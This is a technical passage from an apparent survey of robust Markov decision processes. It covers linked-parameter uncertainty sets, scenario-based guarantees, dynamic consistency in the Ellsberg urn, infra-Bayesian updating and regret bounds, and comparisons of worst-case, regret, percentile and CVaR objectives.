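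RSVF may not terminate, in which case it can fall back on the simpler sets. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) continues this work by also reshaping the sets to be narrow in the direction that matters for the value function.

Expert judgement enters these methods through the prior. In a version of the one-action test modelled on stock control, the analyst knew that demand was normally distributed and knew its spread, and the Bayesian bounds improved much more on Hoeffding's than they had with a uniform prior. But the one-action tests drew the true environment from the same prior that the method used, so they don't measure what happens when the prior is wrong. In that case, the 95% can no longer be read as a success rate.

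### Learning through shared parameters

If an analyst knows how the transitions depend on a few shared parameters, data about one transition can narrow the range for another. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) illustrates this with a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown and the same everywhere.

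Suppose the data give these intervals for two positions:

- 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ lies between 0.70 and 0.75
- 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ lies between 0.78 and 0.84

The rover has never visited a third position, where the chance is 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. This is twice the first expression minus the second, so it must lie between 1.40 − 0.84 = 0.56 and 1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72. Without the link, the interval for this position would run from 0 to 1.

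In general, each interval confines the parameters to a strip, and the strips intersect in a flat-sided region called a polytope. The polytope contains the true parameters whenever all the intervals are right, so it has the same confidence level. The corresponding set of kernels isn't rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in larger sets that dynamic programming can handle. The tightest of these lets the adversary choose a separate point of the polytope for each state and action, which requires solving a linear program for each pair in every round. A faster version computes the lowest and highest value of every transition probability over the polytope once, then treats the result as an ordinary interval MDP.

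Some models contain products of parameters, which would give the region curved sides. The method therefore replaces each product z = xy with linear inequalities. For example, if x and y are both at least 0.8, then (x − 0.8)(y − 0.8) ≥ 0, so z ≥ 0.8x + 0.8y − 0.64. Each replacement can only enlarge the region, so the guarantee still holds for the original region.

The tests used simulated models, with 100,000 trajectories each and a confidence level of 99.9%. The separate intervals already pool data for transitions with identical formulas. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, the methods certified the following lower and upper bounds.

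| Model and number of states | Separate intervals | Intervals tightened through the polytope | Separate point of the polytope for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
| Betting game, 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Mars rover, 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | No result within two hours |

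For the rover, separate intervals certified nothing. Tightening them raised the guarantee to 0.488 and increased the total calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds. Tightening becomes slow when a model has very many different formulas, and one betting model with 185,209 of them exceeded the two-hour limit.

These methods use the link to narrow the ranges but ignore it when they evaluate the policy. For the two bridges, the polytope is the range of p from 0.453 to 0.547, and its rectangular hull still gives a bound of only 0.205. Splitting that range in half and taking the hull of each part, as described earlier for families with few parameters, raises the bound to 0.227.

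### Sampling whole environments

A drone may face a different wind every day. An operator can fly it on many days and use the results to estimate how the policy is likely to do on another day, instead of asking which winds are possible. This requires the environments to be independent draws from one distribution, but nobody needs to know the distribution.

Fix a policy, draw N environments and record the policy's expected return in each. Let w be the lowest. The scenario bound limits the risk, meaning the probability that a new draw gives a return below w. For the risk to exceed ε, all N draws must have missed the worst-performing fraction ε of environments, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 for N = 100 gives

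ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

With 95% confidence, at most about 3% of new environments are worse than the worst of the 100. The batches of 460 random satellites come from the same calculation, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is just under 1%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, which makes the method attractive for large models.

The guarantee covers a distribution of environments, not every member of the family. Suppose the policy fails completely in a storm that occurs on one day in a thousand. A sample of 100 days misses such storms about 90% of the time, and the statement about 3% of new days is still true. A worst-case certificate would have to count the storm, however rare it is. Reducing the risk bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 environments, and no finite number reduces it to zero. The guarantee also lapses if the distribution changes. For example, a hundred consecutive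 summer days can't support a guarantee for the whole year, because they aren't independent draws from the year's weather and include no winter days.

In practice the operator doesn't know the expected return on any of the sampled days, only the outcomes of some flights. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, account for both layers of uncertainty. They train the policy on some of the sampled environments and keep the rest for verification, because the argument above holds only if the policy doesn't depend on the draws used to verify it. For each verification environment, they learn an interval MDP from trajectories and compute the policy's worst case over it, which gives a lower bound on the return in that environment.

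The drone experiment used a simulation with 4,096 states and 15 parameters. It used 300 randomly drawn environments for training and 300 for verification, with up to a million trajectories in each. Each interval MDP contained its environment with a probability of at least 99.99%. The lowest of the 300 bounds on the policy's chance of reaching the target without a crash was 0.71. With 99% confidence, the policy would do worse than this in at most 2.7% of new environments. It did worse in 0.3% of 1,000 newly drawn environments.

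If the 300 returns had been known exactly, the risk bound would have been 1.5%. Part of the difference arises because the returns had to be estimated. The chance that at least one of the 300 interval MDPs is wrong can be as high as 3%, which is more than the 1% that the overall confidence level allows. The theorem therefore permits a few of the bounds to be wrong and compensates with a higher risk bound.

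An operator can also discard the worst few environments to get a higher performance guarantee at a higher risk. Discarding the five worst of the drone's 300 environments raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and discarding the ten worst raised it to 7.5%. The observed risks were 2.3% and 5.7%, respectively.

The chance of success can't be negative, so the original result also gives a lower bound on the average over days. The drone's overall chance of success on a new day is at least 0.973 · 0.71, or 0.69. All these figures assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the sample, which was true by construction in the simulation.

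### When the set misses the true environment

The main objection to all of these guarantees is that the true environment may lie outside the set. The allowance δ covers this only when the cause is an unlucky sample. It doesn't cover a model that leaves out a relevant state, an assumed link that doesn't exist, or a world that has changed since data collection.

If the true kernel lies slightly outside the set, the discounted return can fall only a limited amount below the certified value. Suppose the true kernel differs from some member of the set by at most ε of probability in every row. Then, by the slope bound given earlier for parameter families and under the same assumptions about rewards, the return is at most ε·γ/(1 − γ)² below the certified value. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99, it is 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the same error can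 matter a great deal over a long horizon.

The data sometimes show that a model is wrong. Suppose the robot succeeds in 600 of 1,000 crossings of bridge A and 500 of 1,000 crossings of bridge B. The data from bridge A put p between 0.553 and 0.647, and the data from bridge B put it between 0.453 and 0.547. No single wind satisfies both. In their 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the assumed link is correct, such an empty region occurs with probability at most δ, so it is evidence against the link. The analyst can then go back to the separate intervals, which don't depend on the link but would never have exposed the problem on their own. A non-empty region doesn't confirm the model, because the two ranges would nearly always overlap even if the winds at the two bridges differed by 0.02.

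One response to the objection is to make the set wider than the data require, which lowers the guarantee. The pump's guarantee falls from 4.03 to 3.69 if both of its lower limits drop by 0.05, and to 3.40 if they drop by 0.10. The operator can't use the data to determine how much extra width is enough, because the extra width is meant to cover errors that don't appear in the data.

Another response is to monitor the system and stop relying on the certificate when observations contradict the set. Suppose the certificate assumes that a sound pump stays sound with probability at least 0.7, but the probability drops to 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single test after 150 observations can keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed change at 5% each. Detecting a drop to 0.65 equally reliably would take about 2,400 observations. Sharper tests need fewer, but the policy still runs without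 a valid guarantee until the alarm. Monitoring also requires a safe action to take after the alarm, and it comes too late for an event that can't be undone, such as the robot's fall from a bridge.

The set can also be re-estimated as new data arrive. Each new estimate is another chance to be wrong, so the allowance δ has to cover all of them. This costs little: for 1,000 probabilities with 1,000 observations each, twelve planned updates increase the half-width from 0.073 to 0.081. Old data are the bigger problem. If a probability can drift by up to d between observations, the average over the last n observations may differ from today's value by nearly dn/2, and the half-width for one probability becomes about

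√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + dn/2

For d = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this is smallest at about 570 observations, where it equals 0.085. It rises to 0.093 at 1,000 observations and to more than 0.5 at 10,000. Under drift, collecting data for longer can't make the interval arbitrarily narrow, and the set has to grow by d for every step the policy runs before the next update.

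## Can an agent learn and keep its worst-case guarantee?

A certificate proved at the start covers one policy, including that policy's responses to everything the agent might observe. Once observations have ruled out part of its uncertainty set, the agent could replan by switching to the policy with the highest worst-case value over what remains. The certificate would then no longer apply, and the agent's actual behaviour, which combines the two policies, may have a lower guarantee than the original policy.

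### An urn that reverses a plan

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent wins 1 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is right. Daniel Ellsberg made urns like this famous in 1961, and *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) works through a two-stage version with the same structure.

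Let b be the chance of drawing a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − b. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

- betting on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, with chance 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is at least 1/3
- betting on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, with chance b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b

A worst-case reasoner therefore plans to bet on black. Suppose it now hears that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule separately for each value of b. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the reasoner switches to red.

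The agent will switch every time the choice matters, because after a yellow ball there is nothing left to bet on. It therefore follows the red plan in practice, with a guarantee of 1/3. Without the message, it would have bet on black and kept its guarantee of 2/3, so the free information has halved it.

The preferences violate dynamic consistency, which requires that if two plans agree up to now and one will look at least as good as the other whatever the agent learns next, that plan also looks at least as good today. In the urn example, the red plan looks at least as good after either message but worse beforehand.

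The cause is a linked parameter, as on the robot's two bridges. Here b determines both how likely the message "not yellow" is and how likely black is after it. Black looks worst after the message if b = 0, but then the ball had a 2/3 chance of being yellow, in which case the agent would already have won. Updating each prior separately ignores this connection.

### Rectangular sets of priors

Economists met this problem when they tried to extend worst-case reasoning to decisions over time. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) solves it by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular, where a prior is a probability distribution over everything that might happen. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for tomorrow's messages with, for each message, any member's beliefs after receiving it. This is the earlier notion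 of rectangularity with histories in place of states.

Their theorem concerns an agent that judges plans by worst-case expected utility after every history. Its preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. If the set is not rectangular, the agent can instead use the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

For the urn, let t be the chance that the ball is not yellow and p the chance that it is red if it is not yellow. In the rectangular hull, t and p can each take any value from 1/3 to 1, independently of the other. The red plan wins with chance 1 − t(1 − p), which is still at least 1/3. The black plan wins with chance 1 − tp, which can now be as low as 0. So the agent prefers the red plan from the start and never switches.

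It has become consistent by undervaluing the better plan. The figure of 0 comes from t = p = 1, where the ball is certain to be red, although everyone knows that 60 of the 90 balls are not red. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, object to the enlargement on these grounds, applying a test that the statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952, by which a worst-case decision is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution is itself believable. The hull can fail this test because its worst member may be a distribution that the decision-maker has already ruled out.

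Hansen and Sargent add that the resulting plan can be inadmissible, meaning that another plan does at least as well under every distribution in the original set and better under some. In a second example from Bastianello and colleagues, one bet pays only on red and another pays on black or yellow. For every b, the first bet has a 1/3 chance of winning and the second has a 2/3 chance. Over the hull, however, the first bet's chance is tp, which is at least 1/9, while the second bet's chance can be 0. A worst-case reasoner who uses the hull therefore chooses the first bet, even though its actual chance of winning is half that of the second.

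Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal because they think the coming message adds to the agent's uncertainty. They also quote Paolo Ghirardato and coauthors, who would require dynamic consistency only where ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison. Epstein and Schneider, quoted by Hansen and Sargent, offer a different defence. They distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, and require only the second to be rectangular. For certification, this leaves a bound of 0 on a plan that wins two times in three, though it may describe a cautious investor well.

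The enlargement does no harm when the family is already rectangular. Hansen and Sargent give the example of parameters that vary over time in unknown ways, which matches the earlier result that the hull is exact against an adversary who can change the environment at every step. The enlargement does the most harm when the family consists of all models within some relative entropy (a statistical measure of how easily data can tell two models apart) of a few trusted ones. Its rectangular version allows almost any behaviour over a finite period. Hansen and Sargent therefore replace the limit with a penalty that grows with relative entropy, much as the H-infinity game penalises the adversary for each draught.

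### Committing to a policy at the start

The other remedy keeps the original set. The agent evaluates whole policies at the start, picks the one with the highest worst-case value, and follows it whatever it later observes. In the urn example, it bets on black and keeps the guarantee of 2/3.

A committed policy can still learn. It can test both actions and then use the better one, as the adaptive policy in the hub example did against a fixed adversary. But it can't recalculate the worst case partway through in a way that ignores how the agent got there.

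After hearing "not yellow", the committed agent bets on black even though the urn may contain no black balls. It does this because its plan would have paid well on a yellow ball, which it now knows it didn't draw. Epstein and Schneider rule this out with an axiom that only outcomes still possible should affect preferences, and they design their theory for agents who can't commit to a plan.

The axiom is less compelling for someone who certifies a policy before deployment. That person wants a bound on the average over all draws, including the yellow ones, and the black plan wins 2/3 of the time. Someone who takes over after the message and wants a bound from that point on gets 0 for black and 1/3 for red. The bounds from before and after the message are both correct, so a certificate for a linked family has to specify the point from which performance is measured, as well as the starting distribution.

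Committing to a complete plan in advance also takes a lot of computation. With two possible observations per step, a 20-step plan has to cover about a million histories. An agent could instead decide as it goes, but to still act as the best plan prescribes, it needs an update rule that retains the right information about the branches it is no longer on.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed such a rule as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose models can't contain the true environment exactly. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the theory builds on imprecise probability, the older study of sets of probability distributions. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy listed what the theory adds to that field, including a contribution to the update rule and a connection with Markov decision processes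 and regret bounds.

A hypothesis in this theory is a set of environments, and its value for a policy is the lowest expected utility over the set. For each member of the set, the agent stores two things: the weights of the outcomes that are still possible, and an offset that starts at zero. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the update for an observation as follows:

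- delete the weights of the outcomes that the observation rules out, and leave the other weights as they are
- add to the offset the reward that the policy would have earned on the deleted outcomes, multiplied by their weights

The agent then values each option by its expected reward under the remaining weights plus the offset, and takes the minimum over the set.

In the urn, the message "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and b on black. A yellow ball would have paid 1, so the offset is 2/3 − b. The options are now worth

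- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, with a minimum of 1/3
- black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b

These are the figures from before the draw, so the agent bets on black as planned. The rule works in general because a plan's expected reward equals its reward on the outcomes that are still possible plus its reward on the others, and the update moves the second part into the offset.

The offset makes the agent's choice depend on what it would have won on a yellow ball. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) sets this kind of choice beside a second one, in which the drawn-out colour pays nothing. In the terms of this urn, the two choices give the following worst-case values:

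| Payoff on yellow | Bet | Before the draw | After updating each prior separately | After the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to bet on black in the first choice and on red in the second, even though the message and the remaining bets are the same in both. A rule that depends only on the remaining outcomes cannot follow both plans.

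The last step of the full rule rescales the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This leaves the values in the first choice unchanged and triples those in the second, but it never changes which option is best. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

The infra-Bayesian agent thus behaves like the committed one, and the discomfort about betting on black remains. The rule changes only what the agent has to keep track of. The agent doesn't have to write out its plan in advance, but it must know what its policy would have done on the branches that didn't occur.

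### Supra-MDPs are robust MDPs

The infra-Bayesian counterpart of an MDP is the crisp supra-MDP. It has the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but each pair of state s and action a has a closed convex set T(s,a) of distributions over the next state. "Crisp" means the sets contain ordinary probability distributions, without offsets. An environment fits the model if, after every history that ends in s and for every action a, the distribution of the next state belongs to T(s,a).

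This is the same as an sa-rectangular robust MDP. Each state-action pair has its own condition, independent of the others, so the set of kernels that satisfy the conditions is exactly the product of the sets T(s,a). The environment may also use the whole history and the action just taken, so it is the action-aware adversary of the earlier sections, and everything proved about that case applies here. The pump is a crisp supra-MDP, and its certificate of 4 is unchanged.

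Because the environment may use the history, a supra-MDP can also replace a more detailed model whose states it merges, such as one that records the temperature of the pump's bearings. A guarantee for the supra-MDP also holds for the detailed model, as long as the true probabilities stay within the sets T(s,a).

For a supra-MDP, the offsets never change a decision, except in ties, because the set is rectangular and updating each member separately is already consistent. The urn isn't a supra-MDP because its b links the two stages. The smallest supra-MDP that contains it is the hull, where betting on black is worth 0. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be any set of environments, including linked ones like the urn, and for those the offset can change a decision.

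### Learning which guarantee applies

So far the agent has known the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that has a class of candidate sets and must learn which one the environment stays within.

In each round, the agent takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. The environment is consistent with the model if it always draws from the assigned set, but it may choose a different distribution every time and may react to the agent's past behaviour. Each model has a guarantee, which is the highest worst-case expected reward of any action. The agent's regret for a model is

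regret = T × (the model's guarantee) − (expected total reward over T rounds)

in the least favourable environment consistent with that model. If the regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the agent's average reward approaches the best guarantee among all the models that are true.

Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day. Route B has at least a 0.4 chance of success on any day. Route A's minimum chance is either 0.6 or 0.3, but the robot doesn't know which. With low regret, the robot averages nearly 0.6 or more in the first case and nearly 0.4 or more in the second. It can do this by using A until A's success rate falls clearly below 0.6, then switching to B. An adversary could let A do well for months and then make it fail, but the robot would already have made those successful deliveries and would switch soon after the failures began.

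In this result, the agent learns a bound on the environment's behaviour without having to identify a kernel, which may not be constant. The earlier result on long-run averages, by contrast, needs a fixed kernel.

Work on adversarial learning usually measures an agent's regret against the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy point to a known family of robust MDPs in which this regret is exponential in episode length for any algorithm. Comparing the agent with the worst-case guarantee instead avoids this problem.

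Their algorithm combines an estimator with a decision rule. In every round, the estimator predicts what each action would lead to. The decision rule then randomizes over actions so as to limit the regret under all the models that are hard to tell apart from the prediction. The regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β bounds the estimator's total inaccuracy, α bounds its total over-optimism about rewards, and δ is the probability that either bound fails. A version of the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret per round the agent may have to accept from models within about ε of the prediction. For a finite list of models, β grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and α grows like √T, so if dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the total regret grows like √T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep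 the regret's growth to T^p for any p < 1.

Over-optimism needs its own term because a set-valued model can be true without being informative. Suppose that under a true model an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model but too high. The estimator guards against this by imitating a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the predictions violate that model, and an extra pessimistic bettor profits if rewards fall short of the predictions. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can win reliably and no exploitable error can persist.

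The main application is to robust MDPs with S states and A actions that restart after every H steps. If T is the number of episodes, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

H · √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a different scaling of the rewards. Cutting the average shortfall per episode tenfold takes about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. The new bound is worse for short runs because of its factor of S³. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the extra H, it becomes the smaller of the two after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions. For the same problem with episodes of ten steps, the new bound falls below the largest possible shortfall, 1 per episode, after about 200,000 episodes.

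They reduce the dependence on the number of unknown dimensions Z from Z² to Z for robust linear bandits, which have no states and whose sets are defined by unknown linear equations.

Restarting after every episode also prevents irreversible mistakes, which made low regret impossible in Wang and Si's example. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the word "trap" for a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

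### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems without states, such as bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown chances of reward. The agent stores only the corners of its set, which is enough because the minimum always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. For the urn, it would store b = 0 and b = 2/3. As a check, they gave the agent a set with one member, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

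In the first test of robustness, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change arbitrarily at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and loses 0.5 per step if they are actually 0.3 and 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the test shows the danger of one particular prior more than an advantage over Bayesian agents in general.

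A second test has a milder trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward.

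| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution adds regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls.

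The prior had to be very wrong to produce the large gap. The regret figures imply that the trapped arm causes a catastrophe on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often gains only 0.4 by pulling it in a safe world, so it will avoid that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above about 4%. Even a 10% prior on a risky world would have led the agent to avoid the arm.

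Another test uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. With prizes of 10 and 1, the agent took only the predictor's box whenever the forecast was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal. In this problem the environment depends on the agent's policy, a case that robust MDPs do not cover. The agent knew all the rules, so the test involved no learning.

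Aryal and colleagues say that the implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that it doesn't handle decisions that span several steps. The regret in their experiments also grows in proportion to time. The agent therefore doesn't yet demonstrate the kind of learning that Appel and Kosoy's bounds describe.

### Computation and pessimism

One objection is that the theory requires calculations no agent can carry out. An exact update needs the policy's expected reward on every branch that didn't occur, for every corner of the set. Some special cases have shortcuts. In a supra-MDP, the agent can ignore the offsets and use dynamic programming. In a bandit with constant chances, it can replace the history with the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each arm. But Li showed that when the set links several states, finding the best policy is NP-hard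 even for two environments, so a better update rule can't remove the difficulty.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, though the earlier algorithm with the weaker regret bound is. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T. One exists for the case where the agent can see the adversary's moves, but in the robot example that would mean telling the robot the exact value of p after each crossing.

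Critics also object that an agent which expects the worst of everything it can't predict will be useless. In the first bandit test, the agent never switches to the first arm, even if that arm yields more for thousands of steps. Defenders reply that this happens because the agent has only one hypothesis. If its class also contained the hypothesis that the first arm yields at least 0.6, it could try that arm and stay as long as the rewards were consistent with that hypothesis, as the delivery robot does. The agent would still expect the worst within the limits set by its hypotheses, but experience could tighten those limits.

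A related worry is that remote disasters will dominate every decision. To prevent this, an agent can give its hypotheses ordinary prior weights and take the worst case only within each one. A hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly then has no effect on the choice, because it adds the same amount to every policy's value. This doesn't solve the problem when the agent could avoid the disaster by giving up some return, as in the trap bandit. There the designer must decide whether to use prior weights. With a weight of 1% on risky worlds, the agent becomes the Bayesian agent that met a catastrophe in 65% of runs when most worlds were risky. If it instead takes the worst case over all worlds, without prior weights, it gives up 0.4 per step when nearly all worlds are safe. Minimizing the largest regret, rather than maximizing the lowest return, would balance these two losses differently.

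## Is the worst-case return the right quantity to guarantee?

The cautious agent in the trap bandit gives up 0.4 per step in nearly every world because it optimizes only for the worst one. Still, the lowest return has two advantages for anyone who has to approve a policy. It requires no probabilities over environments, which helps when nobody can justify any particular choice. It also limits harm, because the expected return can't fall below the certified figure in any environment in the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives this protection as the reason for planning with worst-case values when an agent has only an approximate model.

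### Two payoff tables

Suppose there are two possible environments and two policies with these expected returns:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A policy's regret in an environment is the best return that any policy achieves there, V*(P), minus its own return:

largest regret of π = max of [ V*(P) − R(π, P) ] over all P in the uncertainty set

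The best possible returns are 10 in Environment 1 and 2 in Environment 2. Someone who maximizes the lowest return picks B, which scores one point more than A in Environment 2 but eight points less in Environment 1, while someone who minimizes the largest regret picks A, because its largest regret is 1 and B's is 8.

In another pair of policies, the worst case gives no guidance at all:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
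|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

C is never worse than D, yet both have a lowest return of 0. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes breaking such ties by discarding a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This removes D but doesn't help with A and B, since each does better than the other in one environment. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that a low worst-case value may mean either that the policy is bad or that one environment is hard for every policy.

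A regret certificate guarantees a minimum return that varies with the environment. Policy A's largest regret is 1, so its return is at least 9 in Environment 1 and at least 1 in Environment 2. The certificate doesn't limit harm, because if every policy lost a million in Environment 2, policy C's regret there would still be 0.

Regret also depends on which other policies are available. Suppose a new policy returns 0 in Environment 1 and 10 in Environment 2. The largest regret is now 9 for A, 8 for B and 10 for the new policy. Someone who must commit to a single policy and wants to minimize the largest regret would therefore switch from A to B, although the returns of A and B haven't changed.

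### Why regret doesn't split state by state

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose each state's probabilities separately. But regret compares a policy with the best policy for the same environment, so changing one state's probabilities can change the best policy's actions and returns in other states.

Suppose an agent can take 5 now or walk on to a second state. There it can stop with nothing or try for a prize of 10, which it wins with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. The set is sa-rectangular, since only one row is uncertain. The policy that walks on and then stops always earns 0. The benchmark earns the larger of 5 and 10p, so the policy's largest regret is 10, at p = 1.

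Adding up the worst loss in each state gives a different answer. The loss from walking on is largest at p = 0, where the agent should have taken the reward of 5, and the loss from stopping is largest at p = 1, where the agent forgoes 10. These losses sum to 15, but no single p produces both.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, derive a Bellman equation for regret that is exact in any one environment. To plan under uncertainty, they let an adversary pick a new environment at every step, and they claim that this gives the exact minimax regret when the uncertainty is independent between state-action pairs. In the example, this method gives 15 instead of 10. This is still a valid upper bound on regret, because the adversary may keep p constant. For linked uncertainty, they also offer a version where the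 adversary must keep the same environment for n steps. In the example, n = 2 gives the correct 10, though larger values of n take more computation.

Engelen and colleagues prove that certifying a limit on one policy's regret is coNP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, so no fast exact method exists unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing true-or-false values for variables to satisfy every clause in a list. The adversary sets a separate copy of a variable wherever it occurs, and rectangularity allows the copies to disagree. One policy earns a reward if every clause holds, while the other picks a variable at random and is penalized if all of that variable's copies agree. The gap between the two policies reaches its maximum only if every clause holds and all the copies agree, which requires a solution to the original problem. Comparing two policies in the same environment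 therefore links choices that rectangularity had made independent.

Testing the extremes isn't enough either. In another of their examples, an agent reaches a goal worth 2 with probability 1 − x and otherwise lands in a side state, from which it can go back and try again or give up. The discount factor is ½. The regret of giving up is

x(1 − x)/(4 − x)

The regret is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a tester who checked only those two points would find none. Its maximum is 0.072, at x = 4 − 2√3 (about 0.54).

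Finding the policy that minimizes the maximum regret is NP-hard for sa-rectangular sets too. When linear constraints link the states, certifying a given policy is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables. For a finite list of environments, certification is easy because we can compute the best return and the policy's return in each one. Finding the minimizing policy remains hard, as *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves for deterministic stationary policies.

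### Percentiles and tail averages

An analyst who can put probabilities on the environments has more options. One is the percentile objective, which Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes it as the largest y such that the policy's expected return is at least y with probability at least 1 − ε. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level λ, which is the average return over the worst fraction λ of cases.

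If Environment 2 has probability 4%, the worst 5% of cases consists of all of Environment 2 and one percentage point of Environment 1, so A's CVaR is (4 · 1 + 1 · 10)/5 = 2.8.

| Quantity | A | B | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 1 | 2 | No |
| Largest regret | 1 | 8 | No |
| Return reached with 95% probability | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| CVaR at 5% | 2.8 | 2 | Yes |
| Average return | 9.64 | 2 | Yes |

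The percentile doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. If A lost 1,000 in Environment 2, its percentile figure would still be 10, but its CVaR would fall to −798. Both measures are sensitive to the probabilities. With A's original returns, if Environment 2 had probability 6% instead of 4%, both measures would fall to 1 for A, and B would become the better choice. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the percentile objective becomes the worst case at a confidence level of 100%.

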